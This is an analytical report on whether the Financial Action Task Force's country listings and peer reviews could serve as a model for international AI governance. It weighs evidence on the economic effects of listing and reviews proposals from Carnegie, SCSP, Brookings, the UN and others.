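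Other research also indicates that listing hinders money entering a country more than money leaving it. Collin, Cook and Soramaki, whose work both teams cite, used monthly records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent showed no consistent change. The effects of listing may also have varied over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports mostly negative associations between listing and economic indicators from 2008 to 2015, but some positive ones later, including higher stock-market values. A possible reason is that from February 2016 the FATF added only countries that had committed to a reform plan.

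Together, the studies suggest that a listed country is likely to lose some inflows, probably nearer to 2% of quarterly GDP than to 7.6%. Both figures measure how banks and investors respond to a financial risk, so neither is a forecast for AI. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that governments comply mainly because they believe listing will hurt them, a new AI body would also struggle because governments would have no reason to fear its list until it had harmed a listed country.

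### Who pays

Lagarda and Verastegui found these losses mainly in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Recovery was slow, even for governments that did everything the FATF asked. After the FATF took a country off the list, the country recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, perhaps because foreign banks are reluctant to pay to re-establish relationships they have closed.

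*Greylisted and Red Flags*, a survey of the lists by the consultancy Insight Threat Intelligence, counted only three listed jurisdictions from the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left the lists. Al Jarani argues in a law-review article that rich countries have used the FATF to impose a failed model on poor countries, which lack the money to apply it but cannot risk being blacklisted for refusing. Morse thinks the lists work, but she also called the system very unequal in her Burkle Center talk.

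The high share of poor countries on the FATF's lists doesn't prove bias, because poor countries often have weaker supervision. But Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, cites field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were surprisingly among the worst performers. An AI body that graded countries mainly on their laws and paperwork could likewise overlook weak enforcement and pass the countries where the most dangerous systems are.

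### Is there less crime?

Nershi's figures show that practice can fall far short of the law. Ninety-six percent of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Another leak, the Panama Papers, revealed that banks and law firms had dealt with tax evaders, corrupt officials and terrorists.

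Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point to a lack of empirical research on whether anti-laundering policy works overall. They cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. These low figures are not enough to conclude that the policy fails, because they leave out any crime that the rules deter and the extra trouble and expense they cause launderers, and nobody has a good measure of either.

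Criminals and terrorists also adapt. Davis (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of CTF Legislation*, describes how laws against terrorist financing could push terrorists towards cheaper attacks and more covert fundraising. Cheaper attacks might be less deadly, which would be a gain even if their number stayed the same. Al Jarani is more pessimistic, and argues that the rules work poorly against terrorists who fund themselves or use hawala, an informal system for transferring money through trusted brokers.

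The capital-flow studies do not fill this gap. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results concern pressure on formal finance, not reductions in laundering or other crime. They warn that some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels or to stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. Kida and Paetzold checked the unexplained remainder in countries' balance-of-payments accounts for signs of hidden flows and found a slight increase, too small to account for most of the fall in capital flows.

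A similar shift in AI would be dangerous if developers moved from companies that regulators can see to ones they cannot. Data on capital flows and new laws would not reveal it. An AI body would need to track the harm itself, such as attacks carried out with AI or dangerous models released without testing, and start before its first listing to have a baseline.

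## Think-tank analysis and commentary: the FATF as a club whose standards spread

Researchers disagree about how much a listing hurts a country, but the FATF's standards have spread from 16 founding members to more than 200 jurisdictions. Think tanks cite this history because it suggests that AI rules could spread the same way, with a few governments agreeing on them first and other countries adopting them later. The Carnegie Endowment's working paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this argument in the most detail.

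The paper appeared ten months after OpenAI's founders called for an authority modelled on the IAEA, and it treats the search for a single world body as over. It instead predicts a regime complex like the one in climate policy, where treaties, the IPCC, development banks and clubs of large emitters each do part of the job and none has authority over the rest. Governments can choose different partners for different tasks and start without a treaty. This arrangement leaves gaps and duplicates work, and a government that dislikes the rules in one forum can move to another or found its own. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes the field in 2026 as rapidly expanding and increasingly fragmented, so the prediction has held up well.

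The Carnegie Endowment divides the work into four functions and tests existing bodies as models for each.

| Function | Main models | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific understanding | IPCC, the expert panels on the ozone layer | AI changes much faster than the IPCC's cycle of six to seven years |
| Setting standards and aligning national rules | ICAO, IMO, FATF | AI reaches every sector, private companies lead it, and rival powers disagree |
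| Sharing access and benefits | Gavi and the Global Fund (health), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Countries that dislike Western conditions could turn to China |
| Promoting collective security | IAEA, export-control groups, FSB | Software spreads easily, and the United States and China are competing |

The Carnegie Endowment finds the security models hardest to apply to AI. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and programmes so large that even governments struggle to hide them, whereas most AI, apart from the most advanced chips, spreads easily. Fear of mutual destruction also pushed Washington and Moscow towards arms control, but in 2024 nothing similar restrained the United States and China. Export-control groups, such as the 48-member Nuclear Suppliers Group, would suit chips better than software, and would require Western governments to deny China technology while asking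 for its cooperation. Carnegie sees better short-term prospects for early warning of crises, with the Financial Stability Board, disease surveillance and international monitoring of dangerous asteroids as precedents.

### What the FATF adds to ICAO and the IMO

The FATF comes up under standard-setting, after three criticisms of ICAO and the IMO. One is that aviation and shipping are single industries, while AI, like electricity, reaches every industry. The Carnegie Endowment therefore wants existing agencies to write AI rules for their own fields, as the IAEA and the World Health Organization have begun to do. The FATF does not solve this problem, because its rules reach casinos, lawyers and crypto firms as well as banks, but only to keep out criminal money. An AI body modelled on the FATF would need a similarly narrow purpose, such as stopping companies from releasing their most capable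 models untested.

ICAO and the IMO also consist of governments, although private companies develop most advanced AI. The paper mentions the International Labour Organization as an alternative, because each country's delegation to its conference includes an employer and a worker alongside two government representatives. The FATF offers a partial solution, since banks supply much of the pressure on listed countries but companies have no seats in its plenary.

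The FATF's clearest advantage is that it started small and without a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment considers near-universal treaties, like those behind ICAO and the IMO, a poor fit for a time of rivalry between Western democracies and China and Russia. It also notes that treaties are hard to ratify, especially in the United States.

The FATF has not escaped the rivalry, though. The *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024) recalls Russia's suspension and calls the invasion of Ukraine a gross violation of the commitment behind the ministers' support for the standards. China and the United States both remain members, perhaps because neither expects to gain much from other countries' money laundering; by contrast, both expect to gain from leading in AI.

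### Rating countries to steer companies

The Carnegie Endowment counts the FATF among the most successful ventures of its kind. It sees the FATF as evidence that a club of like-minded countries can raise standards worldwide. A similar framework for AI could rate jurisdictions, and the ratings would discourage companies from operating or investing in those with low standards.

In October 2023 the G7 published the voluntary Hiroshima Code of Conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. The paper also suggests, as a first step, that the G7 set up a body to assess how each endorsing country puts the code into practice. Its members would treat any UN standards as a minimum and try to spread their own higher ones.

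The plan gives companies no reason to take notice. Banks risk fines if they are careless in dealing with listed countries, but an AI developer choosing where to train a model might find weak laws attractive. A low rating could then draw developers to a country, unless their home governments penalised them or customers refused their products.

Export controls on chips could serve as the penalty, but the Carnegie Endowment discusses them under security, as a matter for a separate club. The jurisdictional certification scheme of Trager and colleagues combines standards with export controls. That gives the ratings more force, but it also makes China a problem for the standards club, because a government that cannot buy chips even if it follows the rules has no reason to adopt them.

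The evidence for the club route is also limited. The paper names three other Western-led coalitions that later invited more countries to join, including the Artemis Accords on space exploration, but does not compare them with the FATF to find out why the FATF's standards spread. The FATF's expansion was not quick either. China joined in 2007, 18 years after the G7 founded the organization.

### Rival clubs and the countries left out

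The Carnegie Endowment warns that the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, could copy the FATF's club model and split the world economy further. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists an AI cooperation forum that China and the Shanghai group held in May 2025. The forum is far from being a ratings system, but it brings together countries that could build one.

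Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found the United States and China drifting apart at that year's meetings. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, leaders discussed an American-led coalition to supervise access to the most powerful models, with a focus on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The plan excluded China, and PYMNTS, a business news site, likened it to a NATO for AI. The FATF spread by pressing outsiders to adopt its rules and admitting some as members, whereas an alliance directed against China would give China a strong reason to build its own.

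The other warning is that poorer countries may see an AI club as one more attempt by the privileged to impose rules on them. Many already have little part in AI diplomacy. According to the United Nations, 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives in 2024.

In reply, the Carnegie Endowment proposes that the advanced democracies write the standards together with democracies of the Global South, especially India. This would improve on the FATF, whose founders wrote the rules before India and most other countries had any say. But it would leave out non-democracies, some of which can afford large data centres.

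A broader membership is possible from the start. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that the G7 found a body open to all countries, including China. Owners of large computing clusters in member states would report each cluster's location, computing power and users. They would also verify users' identities, a practice the proposal borrows from banking without mentioning the FATF. Open membership is easier for a body that collects information than for one that has to condemn its own members.

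### A G7 process and a G20 forum

Two other proposals draw on different features of the FATF. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommends the FATF as a guide for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that produced the code of conduct. Shankar wrote the article for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that provides its members with AI assessments and certifications and so has an interest in common standards.

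Shankar most values the way the FATF grew from a G7 initiative into a body that includes China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Regional organisations could likewise adapt AI standards to local risks. The new national AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models, could learn from financial intelligence units, the national agencies that analyse reports of suspicious payments.

A safety institute could serve as a financial intelligence unit does only if developers had a legal duty to report to it, as banks must report to intelligence units. The Hiroshima code creates no such duty.

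Shankar doubts that listing would transfer easily to AI. Governments might limit a risky country's access to advanced AI or to the cloud services that run it, but the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. Without such a penalty, an AI club might not grow as the FATF did.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American think tank concerned with technology and national security. Its *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* proposes a forum that would apply pressure as the FATF does, but without a small founding club. The forum would work through soft law on three problems: criminal and terrorist use of generative AI, serious social harms such as discrimination, and the use of AI to interfere in other states.

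The forum would belong to the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, because SCSP wants to keep China from forming a group around its own rules. Any state, such as the United Arab Emirates, with a developer above a set level of computing power would also be a founding member.

SCSP borrows peer review of national regulators from the FATF and the FSB, along with the market's reaction to a bad result. Businesses might leave a country that broke the rules, and investors might hold back, as a source SCSP cites describes in the case of Pakistan's grey-listing by the FATF. SCSP does not explain why investors would respond to weak AI regulation as they do to weak banking laws. A country with careless AI rules may still be a profitable place to invest, whereas a listed country's banks can cause trouble for every foreign bank that deals with them.

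The forum would also give large AI companies full votes, whereas no company has a vote in the FATF. States together would have twice as many votes as companies, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote. Suppose the member states were the G20's 19 countries and the United Arab Emirates, and that ten companies qualified, of which six were American, three Chinese and one Emirati. The states could then have 27 votes (six for the United States, three for China and one for each of the other 18), and the companies 13.5, or 1.35 each. The American government and companies would together hold 14.1 of the 40.5 votes, or about 35%. This weighting might persuade the leading powers to join, but would also make it very hard for the forum to find fault with them.

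### The FATF in the UN's reports

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose members came from government, business, universities and civil society, referred to the FATF in both of its reports. The interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), says that no existing model would suit AI exactly. It groups the FATF with the FSB and the payment network SWIFT as bodies that ease commerce and deal with systemic risks. It mentions the FATF again when discussing how to help developers, especially in the Global South, test and use AI across borders, but not in its section on compliance.

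The final report, which the United Nations released in September 2024, presents the FATF as a way to get countries to comply without a treaty. It calls ICAO and the FATF "useful templates" because countries that ignore the rules risk losing access to markets in ICAO's case and damaging their reputations in the FATF's. It also praises the FATF for responding quickly to new risks, although the FATF writes rules faster than countries comply with them. The report cites both bodies as examples of cooperation between governments and other groups, but the FATF's members are all governments or regional organisations.

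The advisory body did not recommend building on either template. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Possible reasons to reconsider included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control, or the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. In case an agency became necessary, it listed organisations with relevant experience, including the IAEA, ICAO and CERN but not the FATF, whose limited membership would make it an awkward model for a universal organisation.

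### Calls for enforceable standards in 2026

Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating the FATF's standards, argued for the model in Fortune in May 2026. Banks compete across borders but share risks that no single institution can contain, and Wagman sees AI companies in a similar position. The FATF responded by dividing duties between governments and companies, in a coalition wide enough to make evasion costly. Wagman says this changed behaviour on a large scale. That is an insider's judgement, and the rise in compliance supports it better than the scarce evidence on crime does.

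The FATF could start quickly, without a treaty, because it was small, but its rules became hard to evade only after most of the world had adopted them. An AI club would face a similar delay while the technology kept advancing.

The heads of leading AI companies met the G7's leaders at Evian. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States in close cooperation with other democracies. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, advised governments to accept on the condition that they and civil society take part and that the standards be enforceable. It discloses that Google and Meta donate to Brookings.

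Brookings uses the FATF as its example of a G7 creation whose standards were not really voluntary, because breaking them "meant blacklisting in the financial markets". That phrase makes blacklisting sound more automatic than it is. The standards Brookings has in mind would also govern how AI companies behave in the market, such as whether they let other developers connect to their models and use their computing power. The FATF judges countries, so a similar AI body could influence this behavior only through national regulators.

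Americans have meanwhile been discussing a financial model that, unlike the FATF, supervises companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. The two models could work together, with a FINRA for AI supervising American developers and an international body like the FATF checking whether it did so properly.

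### What governments have built

Governments have created several AI institutions since the Carnegie Endowment's paper. One of them assesses countries, but none publishes a list of countries that others should treat with caution.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. According to its policy site, which carries the article *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, developers of advanced AI can take part by submitting a report, which lets readers compare how they reduce risks. The framework collects companies' reports about themselves, whereas the G7 body that the Carnegie Endowment imagined would have judged governments.

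The same site offers an OECD.AI Index, which assesses countries' progress in carrying out the OECD's Recommendation on AI. This is the nearest official counterpart to a mutual evaluation, though the OECD does not ask anyone to act against countries that do badly.

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which the advisory body had recommended. Like the IPCC, the panel summarises research without prescribing policy. The Carnegie Endowment had expected a scientific body to come first, since governments find it easier to agree on technical questions than on rules.

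*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that Washington had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. These resemble the Cold War hotline that the Carnegie Endowment recommended as a precedent, and neither involves grading any country's regulation.

Researchers have gone further than governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers from S (highest) to D. Its indicators of cross-border capacity include whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement and whether its market access rules cover foreign AI services. Both would matter for conditional market access. The researchers rely on public searches rather than country visits like those FATF assessors make.

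The tiers for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) show how such a rating can reward paperwork. A country needs only a policy specifically for agents to reach tier B. Without one, it can get no higher than C, even if it requires human oversight, makes agents' behaviour traceable and takes action against violators.
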